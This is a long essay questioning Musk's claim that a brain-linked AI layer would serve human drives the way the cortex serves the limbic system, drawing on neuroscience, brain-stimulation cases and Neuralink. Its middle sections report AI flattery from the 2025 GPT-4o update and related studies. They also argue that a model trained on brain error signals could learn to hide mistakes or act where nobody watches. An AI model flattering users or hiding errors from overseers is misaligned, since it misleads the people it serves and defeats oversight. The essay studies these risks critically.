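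The patients felt determined to overcome something, but the current didn't give them anything in particular to overcome. This suggests that the region adds persistence to whatever aim a person already has. Quanta Magazine reports that rodents with damage to their version of the anterior cingulate give up sooner when looking for food, an aim that probably comes from hunger.

Stimulation elsewhere in the cortex can produce a more specific urge. According to *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, a weak current in the supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements, gave people an urge to move a particular part of the body. A stronger current made that part move.

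The anterior cingulate may also help register that a person has reached a goal. Oerlemans, Alejandro and colleagues (2026), in *Lesions of anterior cingulate cortex disrupt an electrophysiological signature of goal completion*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 68 stroke patients playing a guessing game. The brain normally produces a distinctive signal about a third of a second after good news. This signal averaged 0.81 microvolts in 62 patients but only 0.05 in the six with damage to one part of the right anterior cingulate. It also follows feedback that brings no pleasure in itself, such as a mark for a correct answer, so it isn't limited to food and other bodily rewards.

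The cingulate is part of the cortex, even though it is traditionally classed as limbic. Musk could point to that classification in reply, but it would not place the source of will outside the cortex.

### Damasio's patient Elliot

Damasio's best-known patient, whom he called Elliot, could reason well but made terrible decisions. Elliot had been a successful businessman until he developed a tumour above his eyes. Surgeons removed it along with damaged tissue, mostly in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. He still scored well above average on intelligence tests, and his memory and language were sound. But at work he might spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort documents by date or by size. He lost his job, put his savings into a venture with a disreputable partner, went bankrupt and divorced twice.

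Damasio and his colleagues gave Elliot stories about social problems and asked what the characters could do. He thought of many options and predicted their consequences well, then said he still wouldn't know which to choose. He also told them that subjects that used to stir strong feelings in him no longer did.

Damasio explained this with his somatic marker hypothesis. When a choice turns out badly, the body reacts, for example with a racing heart or a sinking stomach. The ventromedial cortex stores a link between that kind of choice and the bodily reaction. When a similar choice comes up, the link brings back the reaction, or a simulation of it in the brain, and the person feels uneasy about the option before analysing it. This rules out most bad options, leaving only a few to think about. Elliot had lost these feelings, so he had to reason about everything, and nothing seemed to matter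 more than anything else.

The main experimental support comes from a card game that Antoine Bechara, Damasio and others introduced in 1994. Players draw from four decks. Two pay $100 a card but include losses that leave the player $250 behind after every ten cards. The other two pay $50 a card and leave the player $250 ahead after ten. Healthy people gradually move to the decks with smaller prizes, while patients with ventromedial damage keep returning to the losing decks. In 1997 the team reported that healthy players, unlike the patients, began to sweat slightly before drawing from a losing deck, even before they could explain what was wrong with it.

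Critics have found other explanations for each of these results. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked players more detailed questions, and those who were choosing well could usually say which decks were better, so they may not have needed a bodily hunch. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah pointed out that the bad decks look good at first, because the large losses come later. When they rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy people. The patients may therefore have had trouble changing their minds about decks that started well.

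People with pure autonomic failure, a disease that prevents many of the body's automatic reactions, also play the game normally. Damasio can answer that their brains simulate the missing reactions, but that answer makes his hypothesis much harder to test.

Elliot's case supports Musk in one respect. It suggests, as Hume would have expected, that people cannot decide what to do by reasoning alone and need feelings to make some outcomes matter more than others. But Elliot's hypothalamus and brainstem were presumably intact, and he still did not live sensibly. Drives seem to need a working ventromedial cortex to influence complicated choices, such as whom to trust with one's savings.

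### Refusing food, sex and safety

Some people resist a drive for far longer than a dieter does. In 1981 ten Irish republican prisoners in Northern Ireland starved to death in a campaign to be treated as political prisoners. Bobby Sands, the first to die, lasted 66 days, though he could have ended his strike at any time by eating the food that prison staff kept bringing him. Doctors who care for hunger strikers report that hunger pangs usually fade after the first few days, so he may not have fought the same craving for two months, but he must have resisted it at first.

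Many monks and nuns have gone their whole adult lives without sex. Some break their vows, and those who keep them don't necessarily lose their desires. Maximilian Kolbe, a Franciscan friar, defied a still more basic drive, the drive to survive. At Auschwitz in 1941, he offered to take the place of a stranger whom the guards had selected to die by starvation. He was still alive after about two weeks in the starvation cell, and the guards killed him with an injection.

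A defender of step 2 can reply that in each case one drive overrides another. Sands may have wanted his comrades' respect more than food. A nun may want the approval of her community or of God, and Kolbe may have hoped for heaven. Musk briefly made this reply on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, when he said the desire for power was probably limbic too.

The reply is somewhat plausible. In 2025 Ding Liu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues described neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that become active when a mouse is alone and make it seek company. If mice have an innate drive for company, people may well have one for approval. In Byrnes's theory such a drive could work even when nobody is watching, because the brain would have learned to predict how admired people would react. Sands could then have felt their approval while alone in a cell.

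### Whether any behaviour could count against servitude

The reply is too easy, because nothing Sands did could have counted against the theory. One can say that approval won because he continued his strike, but if he had given it up, one could have said that hunger won. Philosophers have long made the same complaint about psychological egoism, the view that people always act for their own benefit. Its defenders can explain any sacrifice by saying that the person must have got some satisfaction from it.

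To avoid this, a defender would have to identify the winning drive before seeing what the person does. That is possible for hunger, which researchers can switch on in a mouse. For the desire for approval, a defender would have to find the neurons responsible and show that people in whom those neurons are less active are less willing to suffer for a cause. If such people went on hunger strike just as readily, approval could not be the explanation. Nobody has done anything like this for the desire for approval or the desire for power, so Musk is guessing when he calls the desire for power limbic.

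Even if Sands was acting on a drive for approval, no one could have predicted from that drive alone that he would refuse food. A wish for approval could lead a man to eat heartily at a feast or to starve himself in prison, depending on whose approval he wants and what he believes they admire. He learns those things from other people, mainly with his cortex. The drive may have motivated Sands, but his beliefs about Irish history largely determined how he acted on it.

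### In which senses the cortex serves

Step 2 is most convincing when "serve" refers to aims, but only for some aims. Hunger and thirst give an animal things to pursue for their own sake, and the cortex helps the animal get them. The same may be true of the drives for company, sex and safety. No one has shown that religious devotion, or Musk's wish to understand the universe, comes from a drive that arises below the cortex. One hypothesis is that such aims come from curiosity or a desire for status that experience has reshaped.

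The cortex also serves the limbic system in the sense that dopamine's reward signal trains it. But the cortex helps form the expectations on which that signal depends, and it learns a great deal without reward.

The cortex and the systems behind our drives benefit each other, but which one prevails depends on the drive. Nobody can hold their breath until they die, because the brainstem eventually makes them breathe, but hunger can't force a person to eat if they have decided not to. In Milad and Quirk's rats, stimulating the cortex weakened an innate reaction, whereas in mice, artificially induced thirst seems to have overridden part of the cortex.

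Mutual regulation therefore describes the evidence better than a chain of command. Signals from the hypothalamus and brainstem change the value the cortex assigns to things, and signals from the cortex change how strongly those regions respond. Which signals prevail depends on the drive, its urgency and what the person has learned. The idea of mutual regulation could become as empty as the servitude theory if people used it to explain every outcome after the fact. It is useful where researchers can identify what each signal does, as they can for thirst in mice and fear in rats, but much less useful for martyrdom.

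Musk can keep a weaker version of step 2, in which the cortex takes some of its final aims from drives that arise below it, and this version is enough to support step 3. But the cortex can also postpone a drive, redirect it to a new object or, in a few people, resist it until they die.

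## Satisfying a drive without serving the person

Even if Musk is right that a digital layer would try to make the human limbic system happy, the person might still be worse off. Drives work through proxies, such as sweetness for nourishment, and a system can be good at delivering the proxy without providing what it stands for. Satisfying a drive doesn't necessarily lead to the reproduction that natural selection favoured, or do the person any good.

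### What natural selection favoured and what people want

Natural selection favored brains that helped animals reproduce. It gave animals hunger, lust and affection for their young, rather than the goal of reproducing, because animals with those drives usually reproduced.

The drives are reliable only in surroundings like those in which they evolved. Male jewel beetles in Western Australia recognise females partly by their shiny, brown, bumpy wing cases. In 1983 Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that males were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, which were also brown and shiny, with small bumps near the base. Ants were biting one of the males as he tried.

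People do on purpose what the beetles did by mistake. They drink diet cola because it is sweet and has almost no sugar, and they use contraception to have sex without having a child. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, Musk said there was "no purpose to most sex except hedonistic". He meant this as evidence of how hard the cortex works for the limbic system, but it is also evidence that the cortex can satisfy a drive while deliberately preventing the result the drive evolved to produce.

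Hardly anyone regards contraception as a failure, since natural selection has no interests. But the engineers who built a digital layer would want it to make people's lives go well, and they would have to train it on something easier to measure. Just as people found ways to have sex without having children, the layer could find ways to score very well on that measure while doing its owner little good. Unlike natural selection, the engineers could notice the problem and try to correct it.

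### Pressing the lever

Contraception separates the sex drive from reproduction, but the couple still get what they want. A drive can also be satisfied at the expense of the person who has it, as happened with the Parkinson's patients who gambled away their savings. The purest examples come from animals and people who could stimulate their own brains.

*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported the first of these experiments. Researchers at Yale had found a part of the brain where stimulation made animals avoid whatever had set it off. Olds recalls, in an account reproduced in HedWeb's *James Olds*, wanting to know whether animals would seek stimulation elsewhere in the brain. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains that rats with an electrode in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, kept pressing a lever just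 for a brief pulse of current. One rat averaged 742 presses an hour when the current was on and almost none when it was off.

Olds later used a box in which a rat would step on the pedal whenever it looked out of the only opening. Without current, rats pressed the pedal about 25 times in the first hour and about five times an hour or less after that. When each press delivered a pulse, they pressed at least 200 times an hour from the start. Some rats reached 5,000 presses an hour and went on for 24 hours without rest, according to Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*.

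Other researchers tested what rats would endure or give up for the current. Most of them stimulated the medial forebrain bundle, a group of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, a 2022 review, describes rats that ran uphill over hurdles or endured electric shocks to their feet to reach the lever, and rats that pressed it until they collapsed from exhaustion. Another review, *Dopamine and Beyond*, reports that rats will also choose the current over food and water. These rats could learn and plan as well as any others, but they used those abilities to get a signal that no longer had anything to do with what their bodies needed.

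A few people have also been able to stimulate their own brains. In 1972 Charles Moan and Robert Heath described a 24-year-old man in whose septal area they had implanted electrodes as part of an attempt to change his sexual orientation. When he was given a button that turned on the current, he pressed it as many as 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when they disconnected him. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain and found that the current also aroused her sexually. At worst, she stimulated herself all day, stopped washing, neglected her family and developed a sore on the fingertip she used to turn the dial. Several times she begged her relatives to limit her access to the device, but each time she soon demanded it back.

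These are isolated cases, and Heath's experiment was poorly controlled as well as unethical. Many other people have electrodes deep in the brain and don't behave like this. Berridge doubts that the current gave such patients much pleasure, and suspects that it mainly made them want more. That would make the woman's case worse, because she would have neglected her family for something that gave her little pleasure.

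Musk's digital layer would also have electrodes in its owner's brain. If its only task were to keep the limbic system happy, sending a steady current to the right place would be far easier than arranging good meals, friends and a happy marriage. Nothing suggests that Neuralink intends this. But "make the limbic system happy" also describes what the woman's stimulator did, at least if taken literally.

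### How ChatGPT came to flatter its users

Developers train today's chatbots partly on human approval, which is another proxy for what helps people. A user may click the thumbs-up button because an answer helped her or because it was pleasant to read. Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily "sycophancy". *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that is likely to agree both when asked whether films are getting longer and when asked whether they are getting shorter.

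In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people too much. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

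OpenAI first explained on 29 April that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". According to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, this made the model's answers supportive but insincere. On 2 May, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery under control. It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the problem worse.

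The company's tests failed to stop the release for a similar reason. Some expert testers felt that the new model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the formal tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because the small number of users who had tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI had therefore used people's approval both to train the model and to check it, so the check had the same weakness as the training.

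The GPT-4o episode is only a partial parallel to a layer that serves the limbic system, because clicking a thumbs-up is a deliberate act that involves the cortex. But that makes the episode more worrying for Musk's proposal, since even a signal that people gave on purpose, after reading the answer, was a poor measure of whether the answer was good for them. The flattery was also crude enough for users to notice within a weekend, and a subtler version might have lasted much longer.

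### What flattery does to judgement

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people often don't discount flattery, which might be harmless if they did. The team first found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done 49 percent more often than people did. The test questions included 2,000 posts from an online forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 percent of those cases.

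Cheng's team then asked 800 people to recall a real quarrel and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The team randomly assigned each person a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. Many people described a flattering chatbot as objective or fair.

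This experiment compared flattering chatbots with disapproving ones, so some of the difference may come from people who softened after a chatbot told them they were wrong. The result doesn't show that a flattering chatbot is worse than none. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a study of political opinions by Steve Rathje and colleagues, has a similar problem. In three experiments with 3,285 people, brief conversations with flattering chatbots made opinions more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. The flattering chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. Ordinary models, given no instructions to flatter or disagree, had no effect on political attitudes.

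Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include people who used no chatbot, and their results are much more reassuring. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to one instructed to flatter them more, and some to neither.

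The ordinary chatbot favored the user's first inclination, offering 63 percent more arguments for it than against it. Yet people who started out leaning in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. Decisions with a correct answer also became slightly more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 percent of them expected the chatbot to push people further apart. Extra flattery reduced the benefit, but it still didn't leave people further apart than having no chatbot.

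Conlon and Schwardmann think regular users have learned to expect some flattery and allow for it, and can still learn from the facts a chatbot gives them. The studies' results may also differ because people have much more pride at stake in a quarrel with a sister than in a hypothetical investment.

It is difficult for people to allow for flattery they don't recognise. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), beginners worked on problems with a more flattering chatbot and a less flattering one, and mostly failed to notice the flattery's effects. One participant blamed his worse performance with the flattering version on his own uninformed questions. When the less flattering chatbot disagreed with another participant's mistaken theory, the participant kept believing the theory and rated the chatbot as unreliable. Training a model on that rating would have taught it to stop correcting people.

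### Whether people come to depend on it

An AI that people keep returning to may seem to serve them well. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it 12 times over three weeks, often something unwise they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

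By the end, users of the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. Their preference for people was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than that of the neutral chatbot's users. They also rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. These differences are small. The flattered group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group and were no less humble about their opinions.

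In a separate test, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the flattering one. They were especially likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, by contrast, people enjoyed the chatbot with extra flattery less than the ordinary one and found it less useful. Both results could be right if people like flattery only up to a point and most companies' chatbots already flatter them roughly that much.

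Kirk, Davidson and colleagues studied friendliness rather than flattery in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They adjusted one model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions told jokes, shared supposed feelings and acted as though they wanted a relationship. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

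At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. But users of the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster over the month than with the cold versions. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in the future. In nearly a quarter of all participants, attachment to the AI rose while enjoyment of it fell, a mild form of the separation between wanting and liking that Berridge found in rats. The warm versions had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression or general wellbeing.

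Other evidence on loneliness is harder to interpret. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues. The kind of chatbot people received made no significant difference, but those who chose to use it more were lonelier and more dependent on it. This may be because heavy use made them lonely or because lonely people used the chatbot more.

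The trials so far don't show that ordinary chatbots ruin lives, and most of the measured effects are small. But they do show that users' approval of a chatbot, their attachment to it and its benefit to them can diverge within a month, even though these chatbots are much less capable than a superintelligence and have no direct connection to the brain.

### Musk's prediction for the limbic system

Musk seems to have become aware of this danger. He posted on 21 August 2025 that AI would "one-shot the human limbic system", according to Telecomlive's *Elon Musk’s bizarre prediction for future*. An AI that overwhelmed people's drives might look much like one that served them from the outside, since both would give people what they crave.

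Futurism reported that later in the same post, Musk predicted AI would raise the birth rate and added, "we're gonna program it that way". Futurism found this contradictory, because people absorbed in chatbots seem likely to have fewer children. Musk's claims could still be consistent, since an AI that could overwhelm people's drives might also be able to steer them towards parenthood.

But the aim would then come from Musk. His favourite example of the cortex serving the limbic system was sex without procreation, and here he proposed programming AI to bring procreation back. Some users might welcome the encouragement, but others have decided not to have children. An AI that tried to change their minds would serve the people who programmed it rather than the users' own drives or considered wishes.

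### Whether people want more than pleasure

Musk has a good reply to the case of the woman with the stimulator, which is that people want much more than pleasant feelings. They want to know the truth, to achieve things and to see other people do well. Fridman suggested to him that an AI could take its goal from motives like these. A digital layer might then serve a person's considered wishes, meaning what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and had time to think. Very few people would want to spend their lives pressing a lever under those conditions.

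The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar point in 1974. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank with electrodes in their brains. They would believe it was all real. Nozick expected most readers to refuse to use it, and concluded that people care about actually doing things as well as how life feels from the inside.

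People may refuse partly because they dislike giving up the life they know. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine and could leave it for their real lives. When he told them nothing about those lives, roughly half chose to stay. Nearly everyone should have left if contact with reality were all that mattered. But the other half chose to exchange a familiar life for an unknown one, which they would have had little reason to do if they cared only about pleasant experience. So people do seem to value more than pleasure, though perhaps less firmly than Nozick thought.

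Portenoy's patient craved the current, but her considered wish was for her relatives to keep the device away from her. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt had described this kind of conflict in 1971, using the example of an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. A layer that served the woman's considered wish would have helped her relatives hide the device instead of turning up the dial to satisfy her craving.

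Musk could fit this case into the limbic version of his argument by counting every human motive as limbic, as he did with the desire for power. The woman's concern for her family may have come from an innate social drive. But her wish to give up the device also depended on her cortex, which she needed to understand what the device was doing to her family. Signals from deeper in the brain could not have given a digital layer the instruction to hide the dial.

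If Musk said instead that the AI layer would serve the whole person, he would have a better goal, but the brain would offer much less precedent for it. In his comparison, the cortex serves simple drives such as hunger, and it is easy to tell when they have been satisfied. A person's considered wishes conflict, change over time and depend on facts she may not know, so the layer would have to work out what she would want. The closest parallel in the brain is probably a dieter's cortex restraining her appetite for cake for the sake of her health, whereas Musk argues that the cortex mostly serves such drives.

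A digital layer that could overrule a person's urges for her own good would also greatly influence what she came to regard as her good. In Kirk's experiment, a month with a warm chatbot increased people's wish for an AI companion. If the layer had produced a wish like that, she might sincerely endorse it on reflection, and the layer could satisfy it without disobeying her.

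## What would tie a digital layer to human drives

Musk's argument depends on step 4, the claim that a digital layer would relate to the brain as the cortex relates to the limbic system. He believes this mainly because he thinks a fast enough connection would make the layer part of the person. But the cortex has much more than a fast connection to the systems behind our drives. It developed with them in one body, from the same genes, and it can't detach from them or survive without them.

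| What ties the cortex to drives | In the brain | With a digital layer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards from one body | The same midbrain and hypothalamus send signals throughout life | A company trains the layer before it meets its user |
| Shared genes | One genome builds both, and both pass it on together | None |
| Shared survival | The cortex dies within minutes if the heart stops | Servers keep running after the user dies |
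| No way out | The cortex can't leave the skull or copy itself | Anyone with access to the files can copy the layer |
| Little power over rewards | The cortex shapes expectations but can't rewire the hypothalamus | A layer that could stimulate the brain might change drives directly |

Shared genes matter because the cortex and the reward circuits can only be passed on together. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, show how strong this tie can be. Their ancestors were free-living bacteria that moved into larger cells more than a billion years ago. They have since lost most of their genes or passed them to the cell's nucleus, and human mitochondria keep only 37. Mitochondria are probably the best biological example Musk could cite of two separate things becoming one.

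Yet even mitochondria sometimes harm the organism they live in. In most plants they reach the next generation through seeds but not through pollen, and in some species mitochondrial genes stop the plant from making pollen. This removes one of the plant's two ways of reproducing without reducing the spread of its mitochondria. The spread of a digital layer would depend even less on its user's reproduction, because a company copies the versions of its software that sell well, pass its tests or cost less to run, whether or not any particular user has children.

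Engineers could imitate shared survival by making the layer shut down when its user dies. But shared survival shaped the cortex mainly through natural selection, which the layer would not have gone through. The threat of shutdown would influence the layer only if it already had a drive to keep running.

Of the five ties, rewards look the easiest to rebuild. They also play the largest day-to-day role in the brain. A digital layer could in principle learn from the same reward signals, although today's AI models learn from different ones.

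### Where AI models get their aims now

A language model starts as a network of billions of random numbers, or weights. A training program feeds it a passage of text, and the model gives a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. The program then works out a penalty:

penalty = −ln(probability the model gave to the word that actually came next)

If the model gives the right word a probability of 0.2, the penalty is 1.61. The program adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability, and at 0.3 the penalty would be 1.20. Repeating this over trillions of words gives the model a great deal of knowledge. The cortex may learn in a somewhat similar way, by predicting what it will sense next, and neither process requires a reward. At this stage, a model will continue a sermon or a ransom note equally readily.

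Companies then train the model to behave like an assistant. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described how about 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the answers that a model produced. A second network learned to give each answer a score that predicted the rankings:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73 percent chance of being the favourite. Further training then adjusted the first model to produce answers with high scores. The contractors preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

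Later that year Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced many of the human ratings with AI ratings. They gave a model a short list of principles, and it criticised and rewrote its own answers to fit them. A model then used the same principles to compare pairs of answers, and its choices supplied the reward. Developers now also reward models for solving problems that a computer can check, such as sums and programming tasks.

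Human drives can influence this process. A contractor who marks down a rude answer may do so because rudeness annoys her, and that annoyance presumably involves her hypothalamus. But she doesn't know the eventual user, she follows the company's instructions, and the company decides how much her ratings count. In Byrnes's terms, the company does the steering. The user's hunger or loneliness has an influence only if the user types something about it.

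The training also mostly stops when the company releases the model. Many chatbots keep notes about a user, but their weights usually stay the same from one conversation to the next, so a chatbot needs no further reward to behave the same way months after its release. An animal's brain is different. If mice can't make dopamine, they stop feeding themselves, however well they have learned to eat.

A digital layer built like this would have aims before anyone used it. That could be good, because a company might train it to refuse a user who wanted steady electrical stimulation of her pleasure circuits, whereas a layer driven by her cravings would provide it. But the user's safety would then depend on the company's judgement and skill at training, and would have little to do with any similarity between the layer and the cortex.

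### Using brain signals as a reward

Some researchers have tried to train machines on human brain signals. Most use electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When someone sees a mistake, the EEG shows a brief pattern called the error-related potential within about half a second. As *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the brain produces this pattern automatically, so a person can correct a robot by watching it, without pressing a button.

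The signal may come from the limbic system. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) cites recordings of error signals from monkeys' anterior cingulate cortex, which is traditionally considered part of that system.

In 2010 Ricardo Chavarriaga and José del R. Millán had volunteers watch a computer move a cursor, sometimes in the wrong direction. Their program used the EEG recorded after a single move to recognise 75.8 percent of the wrong moves and 63.2 percent of the right ones, compared with 50 percent by guessing. The signals stayed stable for months, in one case more than 600 days. After a few trials, the computer could infer the correct behaviour.

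In a 2016 experiment by Thorsten Zander and colleagues, volunteers watched a cursor move around a grid without knowing that their brain activity was influencing it. The cursor reached its target in about half as many steps as it would have needed moving at random. This may be the closest anyone has come to Musk's picture of a limbic system that directs the cortex without understanding what it is doing.

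Many earlier systems treated the error signal as a yes or no. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) turned it into a probability and used that as part of the reward for a simulated robot arm that had to pick up objects and avoid obstacles. The arm learned about as well as one trained with a detailed, hand-written reward. The paper also notes that many older systems needed fresh calibration for each user, which makes them hard to use outside a laboratory.

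Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures blood oxygen by shining light through the skull, and is slower than EEG. In 2025 Julia Santaniello and colleagues used it on 25 people who were watching or controlling a robot and two simple video games. Their programs used the recordings to classify how well the machine was doing. The average score was 67 percent with two categories and 46 percent with three, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Adding a little data from the person being tested improved both scores.

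Accuracy of this kind is less of an obstacle than it looks. If a detector is right 70 percent of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of 11 readings will be right about 92 percent of the time. But repetition can't help when the person never notices a mistake, because there is no error signal to detect. A machine trained this way would learn to avoid mistakes that people notice, and some of the easiest ways to do that are to hide them or to act where nobody is watching. OpenAI had a similar problem when training ChatGPT partly on users' approval led it to flatter them.

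These signals also reflect judgements about whether something went wrong. A robot can use them to detect that it has knocked over a cup, but not that its owner is thirsty. To detect thirst, a device would have to be much closer to the hypothalamus or infer thirst from the cortex's response to it.

### What Neuralink's implant can and cannot carry

Neuralink's implant reads from the motor cortex, which controls voluntary movement. In *The Merge*, the journalist Ashlee Vance describes how a robot sewed the implant's threads into that part of Noland Arbaugh's brain on 28 January 2024, when he became the company's first patient. The device has more than 1,000 electrodes, according to the UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant*. It detects the movements a person intends to make and turns them into computer commands.

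So the implant receives a person's drives in roughly the same form as a hand does, as instructions to move. If Arbaugh is hungry and decides to order a pizza, the electrodes detect the intended movement that would click the button, but they have no contact with the neurons that made him hungry.

The technology has moved quickly since 2024. By January 2026 the company had 21 participants, and Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reported that one of them, Nick, had used his implant to feed himself with a robotic arm. In November, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman) put the total at more than 30. The US Food and Drug Administration had just approved a pivotal trial, a larger study that can support an application to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible.

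Engineers measure the speed of such a device in bits per second. The answer to a yes-or-no question conveys one bit when both answers are equally likely, and a choice among 1,024 equally likely options conveys ten. According to Neuralink, able-bodied people using a mouse manage 8 to 10 bits per second. In October 2026 the company announced a record of 11.32, according to Jin (2026), in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей*, a Russian technology report. It had trained an AI model on brain signals from more than 50,000 hours of use. Some participants now needed ten minutes of calibration a week instead of ten minutes a day, and in a demonstration the pointer jumped straight to where the person seemed to want it.

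Later that month Neuralink released its first speech results. In the first week, a participant with ALS produced 75 words a minute from a vocabulary of 125,000, with 5.8 percent of the words wrong. In *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (2026), 江流川 points out that the company had not published a full paper or explained whether 75 was an average or a peak. By then, a patient of another American team had used a speech implant at home for 19 months and produced more than 180,000 sentences.

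The software that moves the pointer is already a small digital layer, and it serves its user's aims. It moves the pointer where he wants because engineers trained it to match his intentions and gave it no other goal. This is a reason to think that a simple layer can serve a person's aims. But the success came from its training, and the software would still serve his aims if the connection carried only one bit per second.

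### Devices that adjust drives

Other implants reach the circuits behind motivation, and they mostly change how those circuits behave. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes far below the cortex, and a battery under the skin sends them pulses. It is an established treatment for Parkinson's disease, and doctors have also tried it for severe depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder and binge eating.

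In 2010 Damiaan Denys and colleagues in the Netherlands reported a trial in 16 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder that drugs and therapy had failed to relieve. The team put electrodes in or near the nucleus accumbens, in the striatum, and spent eight months adjusting the current. On a scale from 0 to 40, the patients' average score fell from 33.7 to 18.0. Among the nine who responded well, scores fell by an average of 72 percent.

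Patients who have just had brain surgery may improve because they expect to. So for 14 of the patients, the researchers turned the current on and off for two weeks each, and neither the patients nor the people assessing them knew when it was on. Scores were 8.3 points lower with the current on. The lasting side effects were mild forgetfulness and some trouble finding words.

A patient who no longer has to wash her hands forty times a day has lost an urge that she wanted to lose. The device weakened the urge instead of helping her satisfy it, as part of a plan that she had made with her doctors, presumably using her cortex.

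A small American study of binge eating came closer to two-way communication with a drive. In 2022 Rajat Shivacharan, Casey Halpern and colleagues described two women with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens. The team found a slow rhythm there that grew stronger just before the women lost control of their eating, and set the device to send a short burst of current whenever it detected that rhythm. Over six months both women binged less and lost more than five kilograms each. With only two patients and no comparison group, it's unclear how much of this was due to the current. But the device detected a craving directly and used that signal to suppress it, whereas Musk's layer would serve the limbic system's cravings.

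Stimulation can also create a taste. In 2014 Mariska Mantione, Denys and a colleague described a 59-year-old man who had been a moderate fan of the Rolling Stones and the Beatles. Some months after he started stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, he heard Johnny Cash on the radio, and from then on he listened to almost nothing else. When the stimulator's batteries ran down, he went back to his old records. Nobody had intended the change, and he seems to have enjoyed it. The case shows that a device wired into these circuits can change what its owner wants while he notices only that he likes a song.

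In his essay for Wait But Why, Urban looks forward to this sort of control. The writer Ramez Naam imagines telling his implant to make him hungry for lunch around noon and to "turn down the sugar cravings". Many people would buy such an implant. But once a digital layer can set its owner's drives, satisfying those drives no longer proves that the layer takes its aims from them. For example, it could find a cheap meal and adjust its owner to like it.

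### Whether more bandwidth would help

Musk's case for the merger depends heavily on bandwidth, the amount of information a connection carries each second. He told Urban that if the connection is too slow, the AI is "just going to go by itself". On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, he estimated that people communicate at less than one bit per second, averaged over a day. He said an AI that could communicate at terabits per second would get bored waiting for them, and that it would be "like talking to a tree". He hoped implants would reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within about five years. A million bits per second is nearly 90,000 times the record of October 2026.

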